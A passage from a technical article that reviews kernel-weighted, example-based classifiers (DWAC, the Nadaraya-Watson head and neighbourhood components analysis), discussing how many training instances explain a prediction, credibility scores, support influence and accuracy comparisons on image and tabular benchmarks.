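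Card and colleagues found that most test inputs need a substantial proportion of the training set to cross the threshold, though they don't give a figure. Training pulls the members of a class together, so a typical input has a great many neighbours at nearly the same distance, and these get similar weights. Because kernel weights fall exponentially with squared distance, a few near instances would dominate if distances within a class varied a lot.

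Distant instances can also determine a prediction if there are enough of them. Suppose that the wide-legged trousers lie at a squared distance of 6 from the 5,400 or so ordinary pairs. Each ordinary pair would have a kernel weight of only 0.0025, but their weights would total about 13, compared with 0.84 for the four wide-legged pairs in the short explanation. The ordinary trousers would decide the prediction without appearing in its explanation. R, which the program has to compute anyway, would show whether this happened in the real example, but a user who sees only the short list cannot tell.

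Later work with a different model suggests that wide averages are common. Miftachov and colleagues measured spread by perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights:

perplexity = exp(−Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the normalised weight of instance i. Like the effective number of instances, it equals n when n instances share the weight equally. For the six training instances it is 4.6, while the effective number is 4.1.

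The perplexity of the weights averaged 29% of the training set's size across 55 two-class tabular datasets, using a Gaussian kernel whose width was chosen for accuracy. In a training set of 10,000, weights with that perplexity are as spread out as equal weights on 2,900 instances. Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too many for anyone to inspect.

They also measured how much accuracy a shorter list would lose. One version of KernelICL gives equal weight to the k nearest instances and none to the rest. When they chose k for accuracy, its perplexity was about 12% of the training set and its mean accuracy was 82.8%. With k fixed at five, accuracy was 81.3%. Giving equal weight to the whole training set yields about 70%. The loss of 1.5 percentage points is more than DWAC lost on any of its nine datasets, but the user gets a complete explanation in five instances, which DWAC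 can't offer.

### How often the nearest instances give the same label

The nearest instances may indicate the right label even when the label is not settled. Card and colleagues measured how often they do by classifying each test input from its k nearest training instances alone and comparing the result with the full average's prediction. The table gives this top-k agreement as a share of test inputs, with datasets ordered by agreement at k = 5.

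| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lending Club | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Adult Income | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Amazon | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
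| Covertype | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On the top five datasets in the table, five neighbours give the model's label at least 97% of the time, so a list of that length is a decent guide to the predicted label. Some of the figures make the method look slightly better than it is. About three-quarters of the people in Adult Income earn at most $50,000, so a rule that always gave this answer would agree with the model most of the time. This makes the single nearest neighbour's agreement of 0.85 less impressive.

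Agreement is weakest on Covertype (0.83) and Stack Overflow (0.89), even with 100 neighbours, far more than anyone would read. On a Covertype test set of about 58,000 plots, the prediction from the 100 nearest plots differs from the model's nearly 10,000 times.

Agreement on Covertype also rises strangely little, from 0.76 with one neighbour to 0.77 with ten. If neighbours were like independent draws from the classes around the new plot, ten of them should match the model much more often than one does, unless much of the dataset consists of near-ties. It seems more likely that the ten nearest plots usually share a label and that, in almost a quarter of cases, the model predicts a different one. A user would then see ten neighbours whose shared label contradicts the prediction they are meant to explain.

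Agreement between the nearest instances and the full average doesn't measure which is right. Card and colleagues don't report how accurate the nearest instances were on their own. If they were more accurate than the full average on Covertype, the fixed kernel width would be too wide for that dataset, which could also account for the unexplained loss of accuracy there. Checking this would require only the stored embeddings.

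High agreement on the label also does not ensure agreement on the probability. A single neighbour always gives its own label a probability of 1. On the Amazon reviews, DWAC is right 74% of the time and well calibrated, so the probability of its predicted label must average about 0.74. A one-item list can therefore match the label and still overstate its probability by about a quarter on average. Longer lists have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the hundred nearest instances all belong to one class, they give that class a probability of 1. The full average might give it only 0.55, and the measure in the table would still count the two as agreeing perfectly. A lender who turns down applicants above some level of risk could make a different decision at 0.55 than at 1.

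The k nearest training examples may not be the best k to show. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied this for small language models, ranking training examples by their estimated influence on an output. They scored a selection by how well a combination of its examples' training gradients could reconstruct the output's gradient. By this score, the top-ranked examples often did worse than randomly chosen ones.

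One problem was that some unusual training examples rank highly for almost any output. This should affect kernel weights less, since they depend on the distance to the particular input. But Schoenegger and Roth also blame redundancy, which the four nearly identical boots show too. They take the hundred highest-ranked examples and choose a few that cover the variety among them. A similar approach might work for the transport worker. If hundreds of people have a weight of 0.999, a varied selection of them would better show whom the network treats as equivalent to him, and it would be just as faithful to the weights as the top five.

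### Credibility

Distances in a learned embedding have no fixed unit, so a kernel weight of 0.2, which looks low beside 0.97, might be normal in another network. Card and colleagues address this with conformal prediction, which compares each input with a calibration set that the network has not trained on. For each calibration instance, they add up the kernel weights of the training instances in its correct class. For a new input, they compute the same sum for each possible label. A label's score is the proportion of calibration instances whose sum is no larger, and the credibility of the prediction is the highest score among the labels.

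With 6,000 calibration pictures, for example, a new picture has a credibility of 0.97 if 5,820 of them have sums no larger than the sum for its best label, and 0.03 if only 180 do. Inputs of the same kind as the training data get credibilities spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about one ordinary input in five falls below 0.2. A low value is a reason to look more closely but does not by itself indicate an error. The cleaner in Adult Income has low credibility because few people resemble her, although a capital gain of 99,999 leaves little doubt about the answer.

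The score also depends on class size. A class with few training instances has fewer kernel weights to add up, so even its typical members may get low credibility when the calibration set mixes all classes. The obvious fix is to calibrate each class separately, and Card and colleagues mention class-specific guarantees as future work.

"Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers" also reports tests of credibility on inputs that belong to none of the classes the model knows. The most striking result is on Covertype, where the softmax model and DWAC were trained on six of the seven forest types and then given plots of the seventh, Krummholz (stunted trees near the tree line). Both models labelled almost all of these plots as spruce or fir, but mean credibility was 0.2 for DWAC and 0.9 for the softmax model. Since ordinary inputs average about 0.5, the softmax model rated the unknown trees as more typical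 than real spruce and fir.

DWAC's advantage was smaller with other datasets. When models trained on Fashion-MNIST had to classify handwritten digits, both kinds of model gave low credibility to the great majority, though DWAC's values were noticeably closer to zero. When models trained on CIFAR-10 had to classify pictures from Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, the two kinds gave quite similar credibilities.

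These comparisons change both the head and the score, because the softmax model's credibility came from its predicted probabilities and DWAC's from summed kernel weights. Card and colleagues also tried DWAC with the probability-based score on ordinary Fashion-MNIST test pictures, and its results were indistinguishable from the softmax model's. This suggests that the score matters more than the head. A score based on distances in the softmax model's own embedding might have caught the Krummholz plots as well, but the experiments don't include one.

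On ordinary data, the summed weights are a slightly less efficient score for conformal prediction than predicted probabilities. Conformal prediction can return a set of labels rather than one, keeping every label whose score exceeds a chosen error rate. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data, the set omits the correct label no more often than that rate, apart from chance variation, whichever score is used. A more efficient score achieves this with smaller sets. On Fashion-MNIST, for error rates up to 20%, summed kernel weights stayed within the chosen rate but produced a few more sets with several labels, and a few more with none, than predicted probabilities did.

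## The Nadaraya-Watson head: choosing which images to average over

A complete DWAC explanation lists the whole training set. Wang and Sabuncu's Nadaraya-Watson (NW) head lets the user choose which labelled images to average over. These images form the *support set*. For a dataset of bird photographs, the support set can contain all 5,794 training images or just one for each of the 200 species, and the user can change it without retraining the network.

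### Plain distances and small support sets

The NW head sits on an ordinary image network with a linear layer at the end, which produces an embedding of 128 numbers whatever the number of classes. The normalised weight of support image i is

aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / τ)

where dᵢ is the Euclidean distance between its embedding and that of the new image, and τ is the kernel width. Wang and Sabuncu set τ to 1 except when they tune it for calibration.

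DWAC's kernel squares the distance and the NW head's does not, which matters most for distant images. If two images are at distances of 5 and 6, DWAC gives the nearer one about 60,000 times the weight of the other, while the NW head gives it 2.7 times. This does not prove that the NW head spreads its weight more widely in practice, because each network learns its own scale of distances.

In most of the experiments, each training image gets its own support set of 10 random images, at least one of which must belong to its class. The loss has the same form as DWAC's. On the bird dataset, the network therefore has to distinguish each bird from at most nine other species during training, and it compares all 200 species only at prediction time. For iNaturalist, a much larger collection with 10,000 species, each batch of 128 training images shares a support set of 250 images.

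Wang and Sabuncu tested different support set sizes on the birds. They varied the number of training images per step and the number of support images for each, keeping the product at 40. The error was 46.6% with 4 training images and 10 support images, and 47.1% with 8 and 5. It rose to 54.7% with 1 training image and 40 support images, and to 58.2% with 20 and 2. They suspect that very small batches make the optimisation converge badly, and that very small support sets contain too few images of other classes. Since both numbers change together, the test can't separate the two effects.

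### Four ways to predict

Wang and Sabuncu compare four support sets for prediction. All except the full training set have k entries per class.

| Mode | Support set | Entries for birds, k = 1 | What a user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every training image | 5,794 | Every training image and its weight |
| Random | k random training images per class | 200 | Real images, picked by chance |
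| Cluster | k cluster centres per class | 200 | No images |
| Closest cluster | The real image nearest to each centre | 200 | Real images, fairly typical of their class |

A cluster centre is the average embedding of a group of similar training images. With k = 1, it is the average of the whole class, about 29 photographs per bird species. Individual training images no longer have weights, and no photograph has the average embedding, so the only explanation available to the user is that the new bird lies close to the average cardinal. With k = 1, the prediction is a softmax over one score per class, −dₖ/τ, and differs from that of an ordinary softmax head mainly in how the score is computed.

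Closest cluster mode replaces each centre with a real photograph. A complete explanation for the birds then has 200 rows, each showing an image and its exact weight in the prediction. These images are typical of their species, but they may not look much like the image being classified. A photograph of a bird in flight might get its label from a perched bird, even if the training set contains a much closer match. Using nine images per class covers more poses and backgrounds.

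Wang and Sabuncu suggest using cluster mode for routine predictions and full mode to investigate a few doubtful ones. But full mode explains its own prediction, which may differ from cluster mode's. The two have similar error rates but may misclassify different images, and Wang and Sabuncu don't report how often the two modes' predictions agree.

A user can also leave out whole classes, for example bird species that do not occur in a region. A softmax head allows this too, since one can drop a class's score and renormalise the rest, so Wang and Sabuncu are not quite right to present it as flexibility that softmax heads lack. The NW head's real advantage is that a user can choose images within a class.

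### Accuracy and calibration

The main comparison uses CIFAR-100 and four smaller datasets whose classes often differ only in fine details: bird species, dog breeds, flower species and aircraft models. The table gives results for ResNet-18 in full mode, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Training images | Error, softmax | Error, NW | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, NW |
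|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Dogs | 12,000 | 37.4 | 38.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| Birds | 5,794 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 24.6 | 9.2 |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 22.3 | 19.1 |

The NW head makes fewer errors on the three smallest datasets, by almost ten percentage points on aircraft. It makes more errors on dogs and CIFAR-100, but the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which are about one point. It is much better calibrated on birds, dogs and aircraft, slightly better on flowers, and worse on CIFAR-100. With DenseNet-121, the calibration gap on CIFAR-100 is wider, at 17.0% against 10.7%.

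Wang and Sabuncu suggest that when classes look alike, an image is similar to members of several of them, which spreads the weight across those classes and keeps the network from being overconfident. They do not test this intuition.

A small, well-chosen support set reduces accuracy only slightly. With one centre per class, cluster mode is within 0.4 points of full mode on every dataset and with both networks, and closest cluster mode is at most 0.9 points worse. But using one random image per class raises the error on the dogs from 38.1% to 45.3%. A single average per class does as well as thousands of images, which suggests that training gathers each class into a compact group, so the full average contains a lot of repetition.

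On iNaturalist, Wang and Sabuncu trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on 500,000 images. The softmax head had an error of 43.7%, against 43.1% for the NW head with one centre per class and 42.5% with ten. These differences are within the noise, so the NW head was about as accurate as the softmax head on 10,000 classes. The calibration errors were 15.0%, 16.7% and 13.4%, in the same order. All the NW results on this dataset come from cluster mode, so none of these predictions has an explanation made of real images.

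### How much of the advantage is due to the head

Temperature scaling removes most of the advantage in calibration. This standard technique divides all the scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data after training. For the NW head, the constant is τ. Using ResNet-18 and one centre per class, Wang and Sabuncu found these calibration errors, in per cent:

| Dataset | Softmax | Softmax, scaled | NW | NW, scaled |
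|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 20.2 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Dogs | 16.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Flowers | 22.3 | 4.4 | 19.8 | 2.7 |
| Aircraft | 24.6 | 4.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |

Temperature scaling with a few hundred spare labelled images can probably achieve most of this improvement without changing the head. It doesn't change the labels predicted by a softmax head, or by an NW head with one centre per class, where the nearest centre determines the label at any τ. In full mode, changing τ can change the label because it changes the weight of many distant images relative to a few near ones.

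The NW head's advantage in accuracy also depends on how the networks are trained. Label smoothing trains a network on labels that put most of the weight, here 90%, on the correct class and spread the rest evenly over all classes. On the birds, it reduced the softmax head's error from 49.8% to 45.4% and the NW head's from 46.6% to 45.1%, nearly closing the gap. On the aircraft, it raised the NW head's error from 39.9% to 45.8%, which was still better than the softmax head's 48.7%.

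Error rates close to one half are high for these datasets. All the networks started from random weights. With a few thousand images, the usual practice is to start from a network pretrained on a large collection, which gives far lower errors. The comparison doesn't show whether the NW head would keep its advantage with pretraining.

The two heads also had different training schedules. Wang and Sabuncu trained the softmax head for 200 passes through the data with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and the NW head for 40,000 steps with an initial rate of 0.001. They chose the softmax schedule because it gave that head better results, which is reasonable, but the two heads also received different amounts of training. On the aircraft dataset, each NW step used four training images and ten support images per training image, so the network processed about 1.8 million images in total, 2.6 times as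 many as for the softmax head. The ratio is 4.3 on flowers, 1.5 on birds, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on dogs. The NW head was more accurate only on the three datasets with the highest ratios. These are also the three smallest datasets, so either the extra training or the head itself could explain its higher accuracy there.

There are other signs that the softmax head may have trained poorly. On flowers, its error rose from 47.0% with ResNet-18 to 53.5% with the larger DenseNet-121, while the NW head's rose only from 43.0% to 44.3%. Wang and Sabuncu write that both heads used the same settings otherwise. If this includes the batch size, which was 4 on the small datasets, a learning rate of 0.1 was unusually high for such a small batch. A fairer test would tune both heads equally, starting from pretrained weights.

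The difference in speed is modest. On the birds, with all support embeddings computed in advance, a prediction took 4.00 milliseconds with the softmax head, 4.05 with one support vector per class, 4.78 with ten, and 7.76 in full mode. Most of the extra time probably comes from the implementation, because the arithmetic should hardly matter even in full mode. Comparing a photograph's embedding with 5,794 others takes about 0.7 million multiplications, while ResNet-18 needs well over a billion to embed the photograph.

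### Support influence

The weights do not show whether a support image pushed the prediction towards the right answer. To measure this, Wang and Sabuncu define an image's *support influence* as the change in the loss when that image is removed from the support set. The magazine Computer Vision News (2023), which featured the head under "Underrated Papers", stresses that this calculation is exact, while influence functions for a softmax head need approximations.

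The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Let f be the predicted probability of the correct label and a the normalised weight of the image to remove. The remaining images have a total weight of 1 − a, by which one has to divide to get probabilities again. If the removed image has the correct label, the new probability of that label is (f − a)/(1 − a). If it has another label, the new probability is f/(1 − a). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the influence is

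- log[(1 − a) / (1 − a/f)] for an image with the correct label
- log(1 − a) for an image with any other label

Influence is positive for images with the correct label, since removing them increases the loss, and negative for all others. For a given prediction, f is fixed and only a varies from image to image. Within each group, the magnitude of influence therefore increases with weight, so ranking images by either gives the same order, as Wang and Sabuncu prove in their appendix.

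The six training instances used earlier, of which four belong to class A and two to class B, illustrate this.

| Class | Normalised weight | Influence if the correct label is A | Influence if the correct label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.355 | −0.44 | +2.42 |
| A | 0.216 | +0.18 | −0.24 |
| A | 0.195 | +0.16 | −0.22 |
| A | 0.177 | +0.14 | −0.19 |
| A | 0.036 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.022 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

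Within each class, both columns give the same order as the weights. The correct label determines all the signs, so one can't calculate influence for a new input whose label is unknown. Influence is a tool for examining mistakes on labelled test data.

The size of the influence contains some extra information. If the correct label is B, removing the nearest instance increases the loss by 2.42, because that instance provides nearly all the support for B. If it were the only B in the support set, its influence would be infinite. In cluster mode with one centre per class, the influence of the correct class's centre is always infinite, so the measure is useless there.

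Removing an image from the support set also changes only the average. The embedding was still trained on that image, so the image's support influence doesn't measure the effect of training without it.

### A cardinal and a barbeton daisy

Wang and Sabuncu apply both measures to two photographs that the NW head misclassified in full mode. For one, a photograph of a cardinal, the support images with the highest weights come mainly from two species, so a user can see which two the network confused. Ranking by influence puts the cardinals in a row of helpful images and the other species in a row of harmful ones. Sorting the original list by species would have given the same two rows.

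The other photograph shows a barbeton daisy, which the network placed closest to sunflowers. The influence ranking is more useful here because it brings up barbeton daisies that were further down the list of weights. These daisies differ in colour from the one in the photograph, while the sunflowers resemble it in colour and shape. Wang and Sabuncu conclude that the network relied on colour and shape, which misled it in this case.

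As with the cleaner's capital gains, this inference is plausible given what the neighbours have in common, but the sunflowers may have been close for another reason, such as the background. Wang and Sabuncu don't report testing it, for example by recolouring the daisy.

They also suggest that a user could respond to such a list by correcting the label or removing the confusing images from the support set. Removing sunflowers might fix the prediction for this daisy, but it would make the classifier worse at recognising sunflowers. Removal makes more sense for faulty images, such as mislabelled ones.

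Wang and Sabuncu also ranked the training images by distance in the softmax network's embedding, and found that fewer of the ten nearest shared the new image's label than with the NW head. They attribute this to the NW head's training, which directly rewards placing images of the same class close together.

### Support sets from a single hospital

Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023) later used the choice of support set to change what the network learns. Hospitals stain tissue samples differently, and a classifier that relies on the stain may fail at a hospital it was not trained on. In *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, they tried to prevent this by restricting each training support set to images from one hospital, with equal numbers from each class.

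Suppose one hospital uses a dark stain and contributes mostly tumour samples. In a mixed support set, most dark images have the label "tumour", so the network can reduce its loss by placing dark images together. If the support images all come from the same hospital, they are about equally dark, and if half of them show tumours, darkness no longer helps predict the label. The method can't remove a shortcut that works at every training hospital. For example, if doctors everywhere drew ink marks around suspicious moles, the network could still learn to rely on the ink.

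Wang and colleagues tested the method on tissue samples, on photographs of moles that may be melanomas, and on satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. For the two medical datasets, they trained on data from three hospitals, used a fourth to select the model and tested on a fifth. All networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, in per cent, with the NW heads in full mode. The F1-score, which combines the share of melanomas found with the share of melanoma predictions that are correct, is more informative than accuracy when melanomas are rare.

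| Method | Tissue, accuracy | Melanoma, F1-score | Satellite, accuracy in worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary training | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 58.2 ± 2.9 | 32.6 ± 1.6 |
| NW, balanced classes | 72.0 ± 6.7 | 61.9 ± 3.5 | 31.6 ± 0.9 |
| NW, balanced, one hospital or region | 80.0 ± 2.7 | 69.6 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 0.7 |
| CLOvE, best competing method | 79.9 ± 3.9 | 66.2 ± 2.2 | 40.1 ± 0.6 |

Restricting the support set makes the network more robust, adding eight points on tissue and nearly as many on melanomas. Averaging labels alone does not, since the NW head with balanced classes is about as accurate on tissue as the softmax. CLOvE, which trains a network to be well calibrated in every training environment, does as well as the restricted NW head on tissue and clearly better on satellite images. Wang and colleagues expect their method to work less well when a region has few examples of some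 classes, as in the satellite data.

On tissue from the training hospitals, the restriction lowered the NW head's accuracy from 96.1% to 92.8%. Training also took about twice as long as for a softmax head, 14 hours instead of 7 on the tissue samples.

Wang and colleagues also froze the networks trained with restricted support sets and fitted a linear classifier to their embeddings. It scored 75.3% on tissue, 61.4% on melanomas and 33.9% on satellite images, all lower than with averaging. So networks trained for averaging work better with averaging, at least on these datasets, although the tissue result varied by seven points between runs. The opposite test, replacing a trained softmax head with averaging, is missing here too.

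Averaging over only the 20 nearest training images gave a mean of 80.9% on tissue and 70.7% on melanomas, slightly more than averaging over all of them, and a user can look through 20 images. But the standard deviation across training runs rose from 2.7 to 10.3 points on tissue and from 2.3 to 7.4 on melanomas, so the result of any single run was much less predictable.

The nearest neighbours can also help check whether training had the intended effect. Wang and colleagues counted which hospitals the 20 nearest training images came from, across all tissue samples in the test set. With restricted support sets, the three training hospitals contributed more evenly. If nearly all the neighbours of a new sample come from one hospital, the network may be matching images by their stain. An explanation could easily include each image's hospital, which users could interpret without understanding the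 embedding.

### Pixels, several labels and error bounds

A list of similar images doesn't show which part of an image mattered. *SIC* (2025), an image classifier that builds on the NW head, extracts representative support vectors for each class from training images and adds up the new image's similarities to them. Its network is structured so that each similarity can be traced back to individual pixels. For the barbeton daisy, tracing the similarities might have shown directly whether the petals or the background made the sunflowers similar.

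*SIC* also criticises the NW head for not handling images with several correct labels, such as an X-ray that shows two diseases, because its probabilities add up to 1. Wang and Sabuncu define the head this way, but a weighted average doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1. If every support image near the new one shows both diseases, averaging separate yes-or-no labels gives each disease a probability of 1. This approach works less well if each support image shows only one of the diseases, since the two probabilities then can't add up to more than 1.

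Wang and Sabuncu expected the head to suit medical imaging, where data are scarce and differences subtle. A doctor would also want to know how far a predicted probability could be from the truth. Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, derive such a limit for a classical Nadaraya-Watson classifier, which measures distances between the inputs themselves without a learned embedding. Their kernel gives no weight to anything farther away than the kernel width λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a class's probability is at most

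Lλ + 2s √(κ ln(√(1 + κ) / δ)) / κ

if κ, the sum of the kernel weights before normalisation, is greater than 1. L limits how fast the true probability can change with distance, and s measures the noise in the labels. The first term covers the error from averaging over neighbours that are not identical to the new input, and the second covers the chance variation in their labels.

Murali and colleagues applied this to heartbeat recordings, with L = 0.05 and λ = 0.75. If δ is 0.05 and s is 1/2, which is large enough for any yes-or-no label, the limit is about 0.27 for κ = 100 and 0.12 for κ = 1,000. A heartbeat with few close matches therefore has a wide margin of error, even if all its neighbours have the same label.

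The classifier, trained on 87,554 heartbeats, was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 91.0% for logistic regression. A version that averages over only the nearest neighbours reached 97.8%. A doctor who reviewed only the 10% of predictions with the greatest uncertainty would see roughly 40% of the errors. All the heartbeats came from 48 recordings. If the training and test sets share recordings, the nearest neighbour of a heartbeat may well be another from the same patient, and accuracy on new patients would be lower.

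The limit is only as reliable as the value of L, which Murali and colleagues had to estimate from the data. It also does not apply directly to the NW head, because the proof assumes that the distances do not depend on the labels in the support set. Training an embedding breaks this assumption because it moves each image towards others with the same label. Applying the limit would require at least a support set of images that the network had not trained on.

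## Neighbourhood components analysis on ImageNet and on 300 tabular datasets

The idea of training an embedding so that neighbours share a label predates DWAC. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), introduced in 2004, computes the same probabilities from the same kind of weights, and DWAC's loss is one of NCA's two objectives, computed on small batches. Researchers have since applied NCA to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and to a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets. Card and colleagues tested DWAC on only nine datasets, with at most 20 classes, so the later NCA experiments are better evidence of how accurate this kind of classifier can be on a large scale.

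### Picking a neighbour at random

A classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest training instances needs a measure of distance. In *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues wanted to learn one that would make the classifier accurate. Classifying each training instance from all the others gives a count of errors, but gradient descent can't minimise this count because it stays constant under most small adjustments to the distance and jumps when two neighbours swap places.

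Their solution was to let each instance pick one neighbour at random and copy its label. If a matrix A maps the inputs to a new space, instance i picks instance j with probability

pᵢⱼ = exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axₖ‖²)

where the sum leaves out i itself and pᵢᵢ = 0. The probability pᵢ of copying the correct label is the sum of pᵢⱼ over all instances j in the same class as i. This is the Nadaraya-Watson estimate again, and pᵢⱼ is the normalised weight of instance j. In the example with six training instances, the random pick would be the nearest B with probability 0.355 and one of the four A instances with probability 0.62.

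Goldberger and colleagues considered two objectives to maximise:

- f = Σᵢ pᵢ, the expected number of training instances classified correctly
- g = Σᵢ log pᵢ, the log of the probability of classifying all of them correctly at once

DWAC's loss is g with Ax replaced by W f(x) + b, the sums taken over a batch of B instances instead of the whole training set, and the result divided by −B. The b cancels in the difference between two embeddings. The kernel widths also match, because setting σ = 1/2 makes DWAC's kernel exp(−d²).

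Goldberger and colleagues mainly used f. To predict after training, they mapped the data with A and took an unweighted vote among the k nearest instances instead of using the weights. They mentioned a random choice of neighbour at prediction time only as a possibility for future research.

The two objectives differ most for instances that the classifier gets badly wrong. Differentiating pᵢ instead of log pᵢ multiplies every derivative by pᵢ. The total pull on an instance from all members of its own class, measured by the derivatives with respect to squared distance, is 1 − pᵢ under the log objective and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) under the sum. For an instance with pᵢ = 0.01, that is 0.99 against about 0.01. The sum objective pulls on this instance no harder than on one with pᵢ = 0.99, which is an advantage if the instance has the wrong label and a drawback if it is merely difficult.

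Unlike DWAC's loss, the sum also does not penalize predictions that vary from batch to batch, because it depends only on the average probability of the correct label.

Goldberger and colleagues tested linear NCA on six small datasets, averaging over 40 random splits of each. It was at least as accurate as the other learned distances they tried. Their most instructive example is an artificial dataset in which five classes form concentric rings in two dimensions and a third dimension contains only noise. No straight line separates the rings, and a method that looks for the directions of greatest variance keeps the noise if there is enough of it. NCA found the plane containing the rings because it only requires each point to be near some points of its own class, not all of them.

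A matrix can only stretch, rotate and flatten the data. *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2007) replaced it with a network that maps the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 30 numbers. Deep networks were hard to train at the time, so Salakhutdinov and Hinton first trained each layer without labels to model the output of the layer below, then adjusted the whole network with the NCA objective in batches of 5,000 images. If the images in a batch serve as one another's neighbours, each has about 500 neighbours from its own class, compared with about 13 in a DWAC batch of 128.

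A nearest-neighbour vote on the 30 numbers had an error of 1.08% on the MNIST digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, a leading method of the time. Salakhutdinov and Hinton found that the sum objective worked slightly better than the log, and suspected this was because the sum tolerates outliers. Goldberger and colleagues had found very little difference between the two.

### An embedding in memory for every photograph

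The simple batch method does not work on ImageNet, because most photographs in a small batch would have no other photograph of the same class there. Re-embedding all 1.3 million photographs at every step would solve this but take far too long. Wu, Efros and Yu (2018), in *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis*, instead kept an embedding of 128 numbers in memory for every training photograph and used these stored embeddings as the neighbours.

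A training step works as follows:

1. The network embeds the photographs in the current batch.
2. The program compares each new embedding with all those in memory and computes the log form of the NCA loss.
3. The gradient changes the network through the new embeddings only and treats those in memory as fixed.
4. The program then replaces each batch member's entry in memory by m times the old entry plus (1 − m) times the new embedding.

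The method thus makes two approximations, ignoring how a change in the network would move the neighbours and comparing new embeddings with old ones. Each entry changes only once per epoch, and m rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training. At m = 0.9, an entry's contents are on average nine epochs old even just after an update. By then embeddings probably move little from one epoch to the next, because the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value every 40 epochs. Such old entries would be a serious problem if the network were still changing quickly.

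For a million photographs, the entries take up 0.5 gigabytes, and all the calculations with them take up 6.5 gigabytes. Training takes about 30% longer than it would for the network alone. Wu and colleagues write that their implementation could not handle ten times as much data.

The weights look different from DWAC's but are closely related. Wu and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 and give a neighbour the kernel weight exp(s/σ), where s is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and σ, which they call the temperature, is 0.05. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is d² = 2 − 2s, so

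exp(s/σ) = exp(1/σ) · exp(−d²/(2σ))

The first factor is the same for every neighbour, so it cancels in the normalised weights, leaving DWAC's kernel with a width of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The width matters more here because the embeddings all have length 1, so the network cannot compensate for a poor width by spreading them out. Doubling σ to 0.1 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and training did not converge with σ at 0.02.

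Each prediction is a weighted vote among only the 30 nearest photographs. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet's validation photographs that each method classifies correctly. The last two columns come from a network trained with a softmax head. Wu and colleagues then removed the head and classified each photograph by a vote among the nearest photographs in the network's embedding.

| Network | Softmax | NCA, 30 neighbours | NCA, 1 neighbour | Softmax embedding, 30 neighbours | Softmax embedding, 1 neighbour |
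|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.64 | 70.58 | 67.39 | 68.41 | 62.91 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.27 | 74.43 | 71.81 | 72.32 | 67.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.01 | 76.67 | 74.34 | 75.09 | 71.35 |

NCA is ahead of softmax by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The validation set has 50,000 photographs, and the two methods disagree on 15% of them, so the sampling error of the difference is only about 0.2 points. The comparison does not account for variation between training runs. NCA also trained for 130 epochs and, according to Wu and colleagues, converged a little more slowly than softmax. If the softmax networks trained for fewer epochs, some of the gain may come from the extra training. Softmax was slightly ahead for the two larger networks when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top five. It is safe to conclude that averaging labels did not reduce these networks' accuracy on ImageNet,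 a much harder test than any of DWAC's nine datasets.

The last two columns compare voting with an embedding trained for softmax and voting with one trained for the vote, a comparison missing from the work on both DWAC and the NW head. Replacing the softmax head of a trained ResNet-50 with a vote lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. Training the network for the vote from the start gives accuracy 1.6 points higher than this replacement, or 3.0 points higher if only the nearest photograph votes. So most of the ability to predict from neighbours comes with ordinary training, but training for it helps, especially when few neighbours vote. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the softmax embedding, because Wu and colleagues chose the temperature for NCA and don't report tuning it separately for softmax. On the other hand, the softmax embedding of ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, and its accuracy with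 30 neighbours fell to 73.7% when they compressed it to 128.

For explanation, the number of training images that contribute to a prediction may matter more than accuracy. A complete explanation of a DWAC prediction lists the entire training set, while here 30 photographs and their weights determine the prediction exactly. Wu and colleagues report very similar results with anywhere from 5 to 50 neighbours, so a complete explanation could need only five photographs and their weights.

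### Neighbours that share more than a label

A user would learn little from those five photographs if the network placed all members of a class at nearly the same point, because any other five from the class would serve equally well. The NCA loss does not require this, since an instance has a low loss when some members of its class are close and other classes are far away. One class can therefore form several groups. Wu and colleagues found that it usually takes between 100 and 500 neighbours to cover most of a photograph's weight, although a class has more than 1,000 training photographs.

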